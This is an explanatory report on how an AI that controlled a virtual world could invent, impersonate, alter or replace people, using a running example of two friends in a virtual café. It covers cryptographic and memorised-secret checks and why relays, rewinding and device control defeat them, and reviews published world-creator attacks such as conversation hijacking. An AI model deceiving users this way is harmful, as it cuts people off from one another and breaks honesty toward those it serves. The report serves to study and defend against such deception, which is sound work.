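# Impersonation and Replacement of People by an AI That Controls a Virtual World

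## What a controller of a virtual world can change

A virtual world is a computer-generated place where people meet at the same time, each represented by a figure called an avatar. Some visitors wear a headset that fills their view, and others use an ordinary screen. People go to well-known virtual worlds such as Roblox, VRChat, Fortnite and Meta's Horizon Worlds to play, attend concerts or spend time with friends. In *Technologies and Security Challenges in Metaverse*, Dey, Barradas and Hakak (2026) trace "metaverse", the common name for such places, to Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*.

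The controller of a virtual world is whoever or whatever decides what the people in it see and hear, including what they see of one another. Nobody has that control in a physical room. It makes a controller unusually well placed for spoofing, which means making someone believe falsely that a certain person is present, or said or did something. No AI runs a whole virtual world today, but the systems such an AI would take over are ordinary, and their makers have documented them well.

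### The path of one sentence

Suppose two friends, Alice and Ben, wear headsets to meet in a virtual café every Thursday. Alice is thinking of selling her flat, and Ben tells her, "I wouldn't sell it," and shakes his head.

A microphone in Ben's headset picks up the words. Sensors track the position and rotation of his head and the two handheld units. *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (Nair, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) reports that consumer equipment does this 60 to 144 times a second. Each reading contains 18 numbers, three for position and three for rotation for each of the three tracked objects, so more than a thousand numbers a second describe the headshake. Some headsets also track facial expressions. *From Perception to Cognition* (2026), a study of delay in virtual reality (VR) meetings, used a Meta Quest Pro to record expressions along with voice and movement.

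The headset's software turns the raw readings into usable data and passes the data to the client, the program on Ben's device that he uses to visit the café. The client packs his voice and movement into messages and sends them to a server. The server updates its record of the world and passes Ben's data on to the other visitors. Alice's client unpacks the messages, puts Ben's avatar into its new pose and plays his voice. Munilla Garrido, Nair and Song (2023) describe essentially this route in *SoK*, a review of 74 publications on privacy in VR, and add that the data lose quality on the way.

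The connection between Ben and Alice carries sound and a stream of coordinates, which Alice's own device uses to draw Ben. A forger can therefore make Ben appear to nod by changing the coordinates that reach Alice, without having to alter any video.

A mismatch between what Ben sent and what Alice received would not prove tampering either, because clients and servers routinely change data for ordinary reasons. Nair and colleagues note that a client may take in movement data 120 times a second and pass it on only 30 times, and audio is usually heavily compressed. *Will Metaverse be NextG Internet?* (2022) compared the voice data that entered a platform's server with the data that came out. On one platform, the server forwarded the data unchanged. On AltspaceVR, which Microsoft ran at the time, the two did not quite match, so the server was processing the sound in some way. The processing was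 probably harmless, but the users in the room had no way to tell.

### Separate rooms

*Rec Room Networking 101*, a guide for people who build rooms on the social platform Rec Room, explains networking by describing two players in identical but separate rooms. Neither player can see into the other's room. When one player moves a block, a message goes to the other room and the matching block there moves too. Each room also contains a copy of the other player, and incoming messages move the copy's head and hands.

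Alice and Ben have always been in separate cafés, each with a copy of the other person in it, and messages keep the two cafés alike.

Users see the same virtual world only if its software is built to keep their views alike. VRChat's *Networking* guide gives the example of a toy gun whose bubbles appear only on the holder's machine until the world's builder adds an instruction to send the event to everybody. In Roblox, the server has final authority over the state of the game, but it can also send messages to a single player's device. The *Client-server runtime* page lists this as a normal function, used for instance to fill a new player's inventory. A controller could use the same channel to show a waiter to Alice alone. *Omniscience for the Masses* (Mengascini, Aurelio and colleagues, 2026) describes a brick wall, built on four platforms, that looks different depending on the viewer. A script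 reads each viewer's username and removes the wall for one account, while everyone else still sees it.

Two people at the same table can see different events. Alice might see a quarrel at the bar while Ben sees an empty bar. If she mentions the quarrel, he will be puzzled, but her remark and his reaction both pass through the same server, so the controller can change or block either one.

### Four forms of spoofing

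The controller might begin by adding an invented person, a character it presents as a human being but who does not exist. Suppose a woman named Clara starts joining the table on Thursdays. She is good company and remembers last week's conversation, but no human being controls her. The controller only has to send both clients an avatar and a voice, without changing anything that real people send. Nobody can catch the deception by comparing her with a real Clara, because none exists.

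Impersonation means presenting a program, or another person, as a particular real person. For example, Ben has flu one Thursday, and a program keeps his weekly appointment using his avatar and voice. The company that runs the platform already has his avatar on file, and his voice and movements have passed through its server every week. Nair and colleagues cite a study of 55,541 players of a VR game in which motion alone identified individuals with 94% accuracy. Reproducing a person's movements is a different task from recognising them, but both can use the same motion data.

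Replacement is impersonation that lasts, so that the real person no longer reaches people who think they are still meeting him. Ben recovers from the flu and logs in the next Thursday, but the server no longer forwards his voice to Alice, who keeps talking to the imitation. Ben will wonder why Alice is ignoring him, so the controller can give him an imitation of Alice in his own copy of the café. Each friend then spends a pleasant evening every week with an imitation of the other, but the two no longer communicate.

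With alteration, both friends remain in the conversation, and the controller changes the words, voice, face or gestures that pass between them. Ben says "I wouldn't sell it" and shakes his head, but Alice hears "I would sell it" and sees him nod. In security, a party that secretly carries, and can change, everything two others send each other is called a man in the middle. The controller cannot remove the "n't" from "wouldn't" before Ben has said it, so it must hold his speech back for a moment, which adds to the network's delay. An imitation of Ben avoids this added delay because it does not have to wait for him to speak.

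The line between alteration and replacement is blurry. If the controller changes one word a month in Ben's messages, Alice is still talking to her friend, but if it rewrites every sentence, she is talking to something closer to a replacement using Ben's account. A reasonable test is whether anything Ben means to tell her still reaches her.

### Who the controller may be

How much of this a controller can do depends on its position along the path.

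An intruder breaks in without authorization. The attacker in *Inception Attacks* (2024) can run programs on a headset in developer mode, a setting that many owners switch on for extra features. The attacker doesn't need physical possession of the headset or root access (full administrative control). The intruder can then relay or change what one user sees, hears and says. This gives the intruder a great deal of power over Alice, but the intruder can affect the other people in the café only through what they receive from her.

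World creators are ordinary users who build and publish worlds on someone else's platform. Mengascini and colleagues report 3.5 million of them on Roblox alone, which has 150 million daily users. Inside their own world, creators can use scripts to read and change where avatars stand and what objects look like for as long as the world runs. They cannot reach the operating system of a visitor's device, the platform's databases or other creators' worlds. Their control over voices depends on the platform. Roblox lets a creator connect any visitor's microphone to any loudspeaker in the world. VRChat lets a creator set how loud a voice is and how far it carries for each listener. Spatial, Frame and Horizon Worlds tie each voice to the avatar's position and allow no rerouting. The owner of the café could therefore silence Ben and speak in his place on Roblox or VRChat, as the researchers did in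 tests, but not by this method on the other three platforms, and only until the friends moved to another creator's world.

The platform company has much more control. Nair and colleagues distinguish three positions it may hold. Whoever controls the device's built-in software can change what the sensors report and what the user sees and hears, but cannot read the application's network traffic. The client's developer controls everything the application draws and sends. The server's operator can change whatever passes between users, but works with less detailed data. One company often controls both the client and the server, and if it also makes the headset, it holds all three positions.

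Meta controlled the device, the client and the server when people visited Horizon Worlds on its Quest headsets, but it has been giving up part of that control. Luna (2026), in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR*, reports that the company decided in March 2026 to make Horizon Worlds mobile-only. Days later it partly reversed the decision, so that only worlds built on its newer engine would lose VR support. When people visit on another company's phone, Meta controls only the client and the server.

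An AI can reach only what its operator or the systems it has taken over can reach, but it reduces the labour that impersonation takes. A platform company could always cut off Ben's microphone. Without an AI, though, it would have needed thousands of trained actors to play Ben every Thursday and thousands of other people's friends at the same hour. In the full case, an AI has all of the platform company's access and decides for itself what each visitor sees and hears.

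### Users who can leave, and minds that could not

For Alice, the path ends at her eyes and ears, so she can take off the headset and phone Ben. This is an out-of-band check, meaning one made over a channel that the controller does not control. She also has trusted endpoints, which are devices or minds that the controller can neither read nor change. These include her own mind, which remembers what Ben is like, and her telephone, if it has not been compromised. None of this helps if she never thinks to call, but a controller who wants to keep up a replacement for years must plan for the possibility that she will call on any given day.

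An uploaded mind is a person who runs as software. Nobody has made one. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky describes a worker who orders a temporary copy of himself to help with a deadline. The copy wakes in a pleasant hotel room and takes a video call from his other self, who tells him that his world contains only the hotel and a few blocks to walk in. Karnofsky wrote the sketch to make such people easier to imagine, not to discuss deception. But the copy learns the size of his world only from the call, which a controller of that world could have changed.

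The computer that generates an uploaded person's surroundings might also run that person's mind. A controller could then, in principle, alter Alice's memory of Ben instead of improving its imitation of him. That would take far more knowledge than changing her surroundings, and Karnofsky notes that engineers might manage to simulate a brain without understanding how to alter its workings. So even if an uploaded Alice could not leave the virtual world, the controller might be unable to edit her mind.

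### What products supply now

Commercial virtual worlds can already include characters that converse. In *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026), Epic Games, the company behind Fortnite, announced that creators could publish worlds with non-player characters (figures that no human operates) that run on a large language model. A creator describes the character in prompts and picks a voice. The model composes replies to the player's speech, and software from the voice company ElevenLabs turns them into sound, according to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*. The rules forbid creators from building characters that play a date, a romantic partner or another intimate companion (Epic Games, 2026).

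Meta opened a similar tool to all Horizon Worlds creators in September 2025, for adult users in the United States only, according to UploadVR's *Horizon Worlds Creators Can Now Add Scriptable Conversational AI NPCs* (2025). Meta tells visitors on its help page that they can talk to these characters as they would to other players, and that the characters may look similar to others in the world. Meta (2025) claims that time spent in one popular world, Citadel, rose by nearly 15% after AI characters replaced scripted ones. This is the company's own figure for a single world, so it is weak evidence that people prefer AI characters.

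An AI can speak live in a real person's voice. In 2025, Fortnite had a talking Darth Vader with the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones, which Epic said it used with his family's permission, according to VGC's *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs* (2026). This was not impersonation in the sense above, because the chatbot was playing a film villain and players tried to make it swear for fun. The same technique would also work for Ben's voice.

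Faking an avatar's facial expressions takes relatively little new technology, because the face is already synthetic. To make Ben's avatar smile, a controller can send the numbers for a smile. A photorealistic avatar would be harder to fake, since Alice would look for the small, familiar habits of Ben's face.

AI can now generate environments on demand, in a limited sense. MisterOsiris, a community manager at Meta, announced in *New GenAI Tools for Creators* that creators could produce a full environment from a text prompt and then edit every object in it. Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*, reports Roblox's figure for October 2026, which counts games whose makers used AI to speed up their creation. Creators use these tools before visitors arrive. A world model, in the stricter sense of a neural network that generates the surroundings moment by moment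 as someone moves through them, would not need a stored café. To host Alice and Ben together, it would have to keep their two views of the table consistent all evening, or at least consistent enough that neither friend noticed a difference.

The largest gap in the products above is the lack of a connection between these parts. A language model voices the characters, people build and publish the worlds, and conventional server software carries speech between visitors. An AI that controlled only the characters could give Alice a character like Clara. To replace Ben, it would also need to control the server that carries his voice.

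## What theory says can be faked, and what can be checked from inside

An AI that controlled the café's server would still have to imitate Ben, perhaps for years, without Alice noticing. Its success would depend partly on how well it imitated him and partly on what Alice could check from inside the virtual world.

### The cost of a convincing cast

Someone on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, once asked about an extreme version of this problem. In *How realistic would AI-engineered chatbots be?*, a superintelligent AI simulates one person's whole life from birth. The questioner wanted to know whether the AI could surround that person with convincing companions for less computing power than it would take to simulate a second human being. "Chatbot" here meant a program that runs an entire simulated body, voice and movement included, but is nowhere near as complex as a brain.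 (If no program that simple would do, the companions might themselves be people, which matters more for the ethics of the arrangement than for its detection.)

The questioner assumed people would soon notice that the chatbots of the day weren't human. Large language models have weakened that assumption, but the ways to save effort that people proposed in the thread don't depend on any particular technology.

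The questioner suggested that the AI could detect what the user expects a friend to say and have the character say it, with some random variation. Characters in dreams may work like this. A commenter objected that friends who always said the expected thing would look suspicious, and the questioner conceded that random variation would not be enough, because some people regularly say things that are both surprising and relevant. For example, Alice expects Ben to advise against selling her flat, so an imitation built from her expectations can give that advice. But the real Ben might also mention a tram line that the city plans for her street, which she had not heard about. Random variation will not produce true news, and Alice can look up what she is told and find out if it is false. This method requires the AI to know what Alice expects, which it can estimate from her past conversations or,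 if it can read her mind, observe directly. It does not require control of her memory.

Another commenter suggested using programs that need little computing power most of the time and swapping in real people for deep conversations. The commenter imagined a few hours of these a week with family, plus one ten-hour discussion a year. At three hours a week, that makes 166 hours out of 8,760, or just under 2% of the year. In the thread, a "real person" would be a full simulation, which needs much more computing power. In an ordinary virtual world Ben already exists, so the controller only has to let his voice through again. The handover is difficult because Ben doesn't know what his imitation said last Thursday, and Alice may refer to it. The controller would have to alter such remarks in both directions or keep the imitation's conversation so dull that nobody mentions it later. Controlling either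 friend's memory would make this easier but isn't necessary.

The same commenter also proposed restoring the whole simulation from a backup made ten minutes earlier whenever a chatbot fails, then repairing the fault. This proposal does require control of the user's memory. If Alice is wearing a headset and the controller resets the café around her, she will remember the mistake and notice that the café has gone back ten minutes. If she is an uploaded mind, the backup could include her. The controller would not need to understand how her brain stores memories, because reloading an earlier state would replace all of them at once.

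Another suggestion was that the AI could play every character itself. It is already a capable mind inside the system, so it could make the characters as sophisticated as it liked without adding another mind. The questioner doubted that this differed much from a chatbot that the AI monitors and corrects, and it makes no difference to Alice. Someone else proposed using extra computing power only when the user becomes suspicious. A controller outside Alice's head can look for suspicion in her voice or her questions, but it will miss a test that she plans silently and asks casually.

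The AI may not need to imitate people perfectly. One commenter pointed out that a person who found everybody bland would be unlikely to conclude that an AI had replaced them all. If she complained, a simulated doctor might treat her for depression.

These are conjectures, and they fit invented people better than replacements for real ones. Someone deceived from birth has never met a real human being, so she has nothing to compare her companions with. Alice, however, knew Ben before either of them bought a headset, so she can compare a replacement with her memories of him.

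### When the opponent carries every message

Alice might still fail to notice a good imitation, so she may prefer to test it. Cryptographers have studied such tests since the early 1980s, assuming that an opponent controls the network. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) gave this assumption its standard form. Its "saboteur" is a legitimate user of the network who can obtain any message passing through it, start a conversation with anyone, and receive messages from anyone. In the usual later version, according to *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, every message between honest users passes through the adversary, who can read, alter or redirect it but can decrypt it only with the right key. This describes the café's server fairly well, except for the part about encryption.

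Dolev and Yao studied protocols (fixed sequences of messages) that use public-key encryption. Each user publishes a function that anyone can use to lock a message for that user, and keeps the unlocking function private. Suppose Alice locks a secret for Ben and writes "from Alice" on the outside. Ben's software confirms receipt by unlocking the secret, locking it again for whoever the label names, and sending it back. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, changes the label to his own name, and forwards it to Ben. Ben's software then returns the secret locked for the saboteur, who can read it without breaking any encryption.

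Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part fixes the flaw, and Dolev and Yao prove that the repaired protocol is secure. They then show that adding another layer of encryption, which looks like an improvement, makes it breakable again. They use this to argue that people are bad at judging such schemes by intuition.

*Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) explains that nobody can prove a protocol will ever finish, because the intruder in this model can delete messages. This limit matters for replacement because cryptography can stop a controller from forging Ben's answer but cannot make the controller deliver it. If no answer arrives, Alice cannot tell whether the controller blocked it, the connection failed, or Ben is away.

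Within those limits, a secret that the friends agreed on beforehand does identify Ben. If only he and Alice know it, and nobody can work out the reply without it, then one of them must have produced the reply, even though the server delivered it.

All of this depends on something the opponent can't reach. Dolev and Yao assume that only Ben knows his private function and that nobody can tamper with the directory of public functions. If the controller controls only the server, the friends' headsets can meet those conditions, as long as Alice and Ben exchanged keys by some other route. The headsets are then trusted endpoints and can encrypt the whole conversation. If the controller also controls the headset or the client, it can copy Ben's private key and hear his voice before it is encrypted, so Alice and Ben can rely only on their own memories.

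### Asking the other guests

Alice might ask the people at the next table whether Ben seems like himself. In a physical café, ten strangers who agreed would be decent evidence.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows why the evidence is so weak online. Computer networks with no central operator often give the same job to several machines in case one is dishonest. This protection fails if all the machines are secretly the same one. A Sybil attack is the use of many false identities by a single party.

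Participants can't prove they are independent of one another just by completing a task that takes substantial resources, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proves that a party with 100,000 times the resources of the weakest participant can pass such a test as 100,000 different participants. If the tests take place one after another instead of simultaneously, even an attacker with modest resources can pass any number of them by reusing the same computer.

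Letting established members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either. Once an attacker controls as many accepted identities as it takes to admit a newcomer, it can use them to admit as many more as it likes. An attacker can also take advantage of honest members checking newcomers at different times. If there are 100 honest members and any five can admit a newcomer, an attacker with the resources for only one identity can present a different identity to each group of five and get 20 accepted.

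A human actor playing ten strangers doesn't have enough attention to hold ten conversations at once, so Alice could expose him by getting all the strangers to talk at the same time. An AI with enough computing power can easily hold all ten conversations.

Honest participants also have an advantage in Douceur's model that they would lack in a virtual world, because every message they send reaches everyone else. In the café, the controller decides what arrives. If Sam tells Alice that he had lunch with Ben yesterday, the controller may have invented Sam or changed what the real Sam said. Sam may also be honestly mistaken, if he had that lunch in the same virtual world with the same imitation of Ben. Alice could rule out an invented Sam if she shared a secret with him too. Even then, Sam could vouch for Ben only as of their last meeting outside the virtual world.

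According to Douceur, the only complete remedy is a trusted authority that gives each participant exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that researchers cited this solution most often, and noted that Douceur offers no method for preventing anyone from obtaining two identities. The authority would have to check people somewhere the controller cannot interfere, as the designers of personhood credentials intend.

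### A table of single-use replies

The friends can do better with a secret of their own. Before they enter the virtual world, Alice and Ben meet in person and memorise a table. Each row pairs a bird's name with a random two-digit number, such as heron 47, magpie 08 or wren 93. To test Ben, Alice says the next bird's name and he answers with its number. They never use a row twice, so a controller that has recorded every earlier Thursday has learned nothing about the next row.

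An imitation that has to guess has a one in 100 chance of getting a row right. Its chance of getting three rows right is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

But the controller can get the answer from the real Ben instead of guessing. He is sitting in his own copy of the café with an imitation of Alice. When Alice says "heron" to the imitation of Ben, the controller has the imitation of Alice say "heron" to the real Ben. He answers 47, and the imitation of Ben repeats 47 to Alice. Passing a test question to the genuine person and returning their answer is called a relay attack. It works every time, no matter how many rows Alice asks for. Alice can't reliably detect it by timing the answers, because Ben's pause while he remembers a number can easily hide the fraction of a second that the relay adds.

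A correct number still shows Alice that Ben was recently online and willing to answer what he took to be her question. If Ben has died or left the platform for good, the controller cannot pass the test unless it collected replies in advance, perhaps by having its imitation of Alice ask him for 30 rows in one evening. The friends can prevent this stockpiling by using exactly three rows each Thursday, in a fixed order, and refusing any further requests. Replacing Ben permanently then becomes much harder, because the controller needs the real Ben to turn up every week.

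After the test, the imitation can go back to saying whatever the controller chooses. To prevent that, the reply has to depend on the message as well as on the row. Suppose each row has two numbers, one for each piece of advice Ben might give. For heron, 47 means "keep the flat" and 82 means "sell it". Ben says, "Keep the flat, 47." The controller can deliver this or block it. To make Alice hear "Sell it", it must supply 82, which it has never seen, so its chance of guessing correctly is one in 100. Using three rows for the same advice brings this back to one in a million.

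Each number has to stand for the advice itself. If the numbers stood for "yes" and "no", the controller could change Alice's question from "Should I sell?" to "Should I keep it?" and pass on Ben's honest yes. Ben must also use each row only once, because a controller that obtained both numbers could choose which one to pass on.

If there are more than two possible messages, the friends can number them and replace the table with a small calculation. For each use they memorise two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, between 0 and 96. To send message number *m*, Ben works out *a* × *m* + *b*, divides by 97 and gives the remainder as his reply. Suppose *a* is 23, *b* is 58 and "keep the flat" is message 2. Then 23 × 2 + 58 = 104, which leaves a remainder of 7, so Ben says "07". If he had sent message 1, "sell it", the reply would have been 81. A controller that sees message 2 with the reply 07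 still can't work out *a*. Each of the 97 possible values of *a* would give a different reply for message 1, and all are equally likely, so the controller has a one in 97 chance of forging the right reply, however much computing power it has.

Three such replies for one message would reduce the forger's chance to about one in 900,000, but they would use up six secret numbers, or twelve digits. To protect one message a week, each friend would have to learn 624 digits a year and forget none of them. The hundreds of other sentences in Thursday's conversation would still be unprotected. The friends could keep the numbers in paper notebooks, as long as the headsets' cameras couldn't see them, but someone who can take off a headset to read a notebook can usually make a phone call instead.

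### Secrets that a person can reuse

It would help if the friends could learn one secret and use it for years. In *Secure Human Identification Protocols*, Hopper and Blum looked for a way people could do this in their heads, without having to trust a device. Their example was a traveller who has lost his luggage and needs to identify himself to a computer over a line that an adversary may control.

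In one version of their first protocol, the computer shows the user a long row of digits. The user adds up the digits at certain memorised positions and reports the last digit of the total. An eavesdropper who recorded enough correct answers could work out the positions by solving a set of equations, so the user deliberately gives some wrong answers. As far as anyone knows, the errors make the equations extremely hard to solve.

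Hopper and Blum attached the system to a Coke machine in their department and gave a free Coke to anyone who passed. Each attempt had seven rounds, with rows of 200 digits and 15 secret positions. In one week, 54 people made 195 attempts, of which 155 succeeded, and the successful attempts took 166 seconds on average. This shows that people can use the system, at least in a university computer science department with a free Coke as the reward, but nearly three minutes is a long time to spend proving who you are whenever you greet someone.

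It also protects only against an attacker who only listens. An active attacker can send the same row of digits again and again until the deliberate errors stand out, and then solve the equations. An imitation of Alice could do this to Ben over several Thursdays. Hopper and Blum's second protocol therefore lets the user check that each challenge came from the right partner before answering it. If it didn't, he refuses to answer and treats the channel as compromised. For a confidence of one in a million, this takes at least 576 single-digit additions, plus a lot of searching through rows of digits. Hopper and Blum thought that about a tenth of the population could carry out protocols like theirs, in around five minutes. They suggested a goal of nine people in ten, in ten seconds.

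Even the second protocol would not stop a relay. The security definition it is meant to satisfy covers an attacker who studies earlier sessions and then faces one of the two parties alone. It doesn't cover interference while the two genuine parties are talking to each other, which the café's controller is in a position to carry out.

A computer could do the arithmetic, but then the user would have to trust it. *Human Computable Passwords* (Blocki, Blum and Datta, 2013) proposes a compromise with a "semi-trusted" computer, which the user trusts to store information and calculate correctly. The user could not trust a headset that the controller runs to do even these things.

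Designers of security for virtual worlds tend to leave identity checks entirely to the device. *A Secure Authentication Framework to Guarantee the Traceability of Avatars in Metaverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system meant to stop malicious players from copying an avatar's looks, using a stolen device or replaying old identity data. An identity provider in the physical world checks each player and issues a signed token containing an iris template and a public key. When Alice's software challenges Ben's avatar, his device takes an iris sample, embeds the challenge in it and signs the result with his private key, and her software verifies it. The players don't have to do anything, which is one of the design goals.

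This convenience is sensible against another player, but it is a weakness against a controller that runs the devices. Ben's device would automatically answer a forwarded challenge without his knowledge, while an imitation of him talked to Alice. Alice's client would then display that Ben had passed, and it could just as easily display this if he had failed.

### Codes read aloud

The makers of encrypted telephones faced a problem much like Alice's. Two people want a private call, but they share no secret and have no authority they both trust. Encrypted telephones divide the work of solving this between the device and the user.

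*Security and Usability Aspects of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks on ZRTP* (Petraschek, Hoeher and colleagues, 2008) analyses a widely discussed solution. Under ZRTP, a protocol for internet calls, the two telephones exchange numbers from which they, but not an eavesdropper, can calculate the same encryption key (a Diffie–Hellman exchange). A man in the middle can defeat this by setting up a separate key with each caller, then decrypting and re-encrypting everything that passes between them. To expose him, each telephone displays a few characters or words that depend on the exchange, and the callers read them to each other. These codes match if the callers share one key, and almost certainly differ if there is a man in the middle.

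The man in the middle could also change the spoken code if he could say it in the right voice. *Zphone and the "rich little attack"*, a blog post named after the impressionist Rich Little, describes a discussion of this problem with Phil Zimmermann, who designed one such telephone system. At the time, the attack seemed to require a gifted mimic.

In *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, Shirvanian and Saxena (2014) combined existing speech-recognition and speech-synthesis tools to automatically imitate a caller reading out a code. They concluded that the voice channel does not give the assurance that these telephones depend on. SPIES Lab, Saxena's research group, reports that both people and machines find a short forged code harder to detect than longer imitated speech, presumably because a couple of words contain little of what makes a voice familiar.

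The users have to compare the codes and judge whether the voice is genuine, and they make mistakes even without any clever imitation. Shirvanian and Saxena (2015), in *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones*, tested 128 online participants and found that an attacker could go undetected about 30% of the time when the code was two words long. To address this, Shirvanian and Saxena (2017), in *CCCP*, had software transcribe the spoken code and compare it. This prevents errors from careless comparison, but it only helps a user who has software she can trust.

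In the café, the codes would fail in different ways depending on what the AI controls. If it controlled only the server, it would have to imitate Ben reading a code, which is a small task for an AI that has already been imitating him all evening. If it also controlled the clients, it could show both friends the same code without imitating anything.

The memorised numbers can repair the spoken code, but only for people who control their own devices and can trust their headsets. Ben treats the code on his display as the message *m* and answers with the remainder from *a* × *m* + *b*. If a man in the middle has made two separate exchanges, Alice's code will probably differ from Ben's, and so will the reply she expects. With codes and replies from 0 to 96, an attacker gets through only if the codes happen to coincide or it guesses the reply. The chance of that is about 2% altogether, and longer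 codes and replies would lower it. Relaying Ben's answer no longer works, because it is correct only for his own connection. The encryption then protects everything the friends say, so they need just one memorised calculation per evening, a large improvement on 624 digits for 52 pieces of advice.

### A mind on the controller's computer

The uploaded mind has the opposite problem. Suppose Alice runs as software on the controller's computer. She still remembers the table from her kitchen, but her memory is now data on her opponent's machine.

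The controller would not have to understand that data. It could copy Alice, have an imitation of Ben ask the copy what heron stands for, and then delete the copy. Both friends know the whole table, so the controller doesn't need the real Ben. It could also rewind Alice. If the imitation says 00 and Alice frowns, the controller restores her to the moment before and tries 01. It needs at most 100 attempts for each row, so at most 300 for the three-row test, which a guesser would pass once in a million tries. Alice remembers only the last attempt, in which every answer was right. Paulson notes that in the standard model, an intruder cannot guess secret random numbers. Rewinding lets the controller guess them whenever they are short enough for a person to remember.

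A digital signature would hold up better. Ben uses a private key to sign a message, and Alice needs only his public key to check it. A copy of Alice could reveal the public key, but that key can't be used to forge a signature, and there are far too many possible signatures to try one by one. So if Ben lives outside the virtual world and keeps his private key on a device he trusts, and Alice memorised his public key before her upload, she could in principle recognise a genuine message from him.

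Alice would have to do the calculations in her head, since the controller could alter any paper or calculator in her world. These calculations are far harder than what Hopper and Blum asked of their volunteers. A digital mind might have the time and patience for them, but nobody knows. Rewinding Alice to an earlier state would also make old messages look new. She might pick a random number and ask Ben to sign it together with his reply, to prove that the reply is fresh. If the controller then restored her from a backup and reproduced the same surroundings, she would pick the same number again, and Ben's signed reply from last year would match it. And if the controller could edit her mind selectively, it could replace the public key she remembers or make her feel that she had already checked.

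To do better, Alice would need a computer that its operator could not fully control. Two kinds of technology are meant to provide something like this for ordinary data. Nobody has applied either to an uploaded mind, so what follows extrapolates from their use on ordinary data.

Attested hardware is a chip that prevents a machine's owner from reading or changing a program's memory, and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. If Alice's mind ran inside such a chip, the controller could supply her surroundings but not read or edit her thoughts. She would again be a trusted endpoint, roughly like someone wearing a headset she cannot take off. The chip would also have to refuse old backups, or the controller could still rewind her. But Alice would receive the signed statement through the world that the controller generates, and a mind on an unprotected machine could be shown an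 identical-looking one. Ben, who is outside, can check the statement on his own equipment. He can then send a secret that they agreed on before the upload directly into the chip, encrypted so that only the program inside can read it. If the chip is genuine, Alice will learn from Ben that she is safe, but if it isn't, the controller can copy the secret from her memory and send the message itself.

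Encrypted computation lets a computer process data that it cannot read. Its best-known form is fully homomorphic encryption. A controller that ran an encrypted Alice would not know which parts of the data were her memories of Ben, so it could not selectively change them. It could still stop the program or restart it from an earlier encrypted state. Encryption also does not by itself prove that the computer ran the right program, so Alice would need another technique to check that. Existing methods are enormously slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious problem for running a whole brain.

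Even with unlimited speed, someone has to hold the key, because Alice's speech leaves the computation encrypted and must be decrypted before anyone can hear it. If the controller has the key, the encryption does not protect her from it. If Ben has the key, he can decrypt her words and encrypt his replies on his own device, and the controller carries messages it cannot read. Alice would then depend on Ben to keep the key safe, much as she would depend on the manufacturer of an attested chip. She would have to choose whom to trust before the upload, while she could still check.

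## Attacks demonstrated on existing virtual worlds

Nobody has yet tested an AI controller on people like Alice and Ben. Researchers have instead taken control of parts of real platforms, with a person doing the work that the AI would do. Their experiments show which deceptions current software allows, and a few also recorded what the deceived people noticed.

### Spying with a world creator's tools

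A world creator's control is probably the easiest kind to get. Andrea Mengascini first studied what a malicious visitor could learn in virtual worlds that run in a web browser. He presented this work at a security conference in 2024, according to CISPA, the German research centre where he works. Such visitors have to use methods such as inspecting a program's memory or network traffic. Mengascini and colleagues then studied how much a creator could do using only the official tools.

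The researchers began with 561 listings from search engines, app stores and databases. They removed duplicates and platforms that charged for entry, were closed to the public or had no world-building, then kept the 25 most popular of the rest. They fully categorised the creation tools of 14. Most of the other 11 charged creators a fee or gave them no way to program a world's behaviour. They then chose five platforms that covered the main kinds of tool (VRChat, Roblox, Spatial, Frame and Horizon Worlds) and tried five new attacks on them.

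Four of the attacks let a world's creator spy on users. On VRChat and Roblox, the creator could listen to any conversation in the world, at any distance and through walls. On VRChat, Roblox and Spatial, the creator could sit in a hidden room and watch screens fed by invisible cameras. On all five platforms, the creator could build walls that look solid from one side and transparent from the other. The creator could also move their viewpoint away from their avatar on all five, though on Frame this meant little more than zooming out and panning in a browser.

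What an attacker learns by spying would also help it impersonate someone. A café owner who had listened to Alice and Ben for a month would know about the flat and would have hours of Ben's voice, since the researchers could record voice without noticeable loss.

The team also rebuilt five attacks that, in earlier research, had required more skill, a software flaw or a developer's access. One recognises the same visitor across sessions, another records who spends time with whom, and a third freezes a visitor in place or keeps moving them somewhere out of reach. On Roblox, the platform's own AI coding assistant produced several of the scripts from a short prompt. The researchers did not combine these attacks into a plan for replacing anyone, but a creator could use them to work out which visitor is Ben, learn that he meets Alice on Thursdays, and keep him away from the table.

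### Speaking in a friend's place

The fifth attack, conversation hijacking, is the closest to this report's subject. Alice and Ben are talking in a world that the attacker built. The attacker mutes Ben for Alice and transmits their own voice to her instead. Ben's avatar is still sitting opposite her, so she believes Ben is speaking. On Roblox, the attacker can also display a fake "speaking" icon beside Ben's name.

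Mengascini and colleagues got this attack to work only on VRChat and Roblox, the two platforms that give creators enough control over voices. They report that neither Ben nor the people around him would see or hear any sign of it. This is true of the display, but the conversation might reveal the attack. They describe the attack as replacing what Alice hears from Ben while leaving her own voice unchanged. If the attacker tells her to sell the flat and she replies, "I thought you were against it," the real Ben will hear her answer a remark he never made. Ben also still controls his avatar, so Alice may see it shake its head while the voice she hears says yes.

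These objections are inferences, since the researchers did not try the attack on unsuspecting friends. The objections suggest that the attack as built would work better for a sentence or two than for a whole evening of conversation.

Hijacking a conversation also needs a human operator, who has to follow what people are saying, pick the right moment and answer in character. Mengascini and colleagues concluded that the platforms' tools could not do this automatically. The four spying attacks, by contrast, can run as scripts, at least when the creator is watching a fixed place. Mengascini and colleagues suggested that a hijacker could use a cloned voice, which recent software can make from a few seconds of audio, but did not measure whether a clone would fool anyone.

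The need for an operator probably doesn't limit an AI very much, although this too is an inference. The attacker's voice enters the world through an ordinary account, so a program that could listen, compose a reply and speak in Ben's voice might take over the operator's job without using the platform's scripting tools. Fortnite's talking Darth Vader already did something similar for a fictional character.

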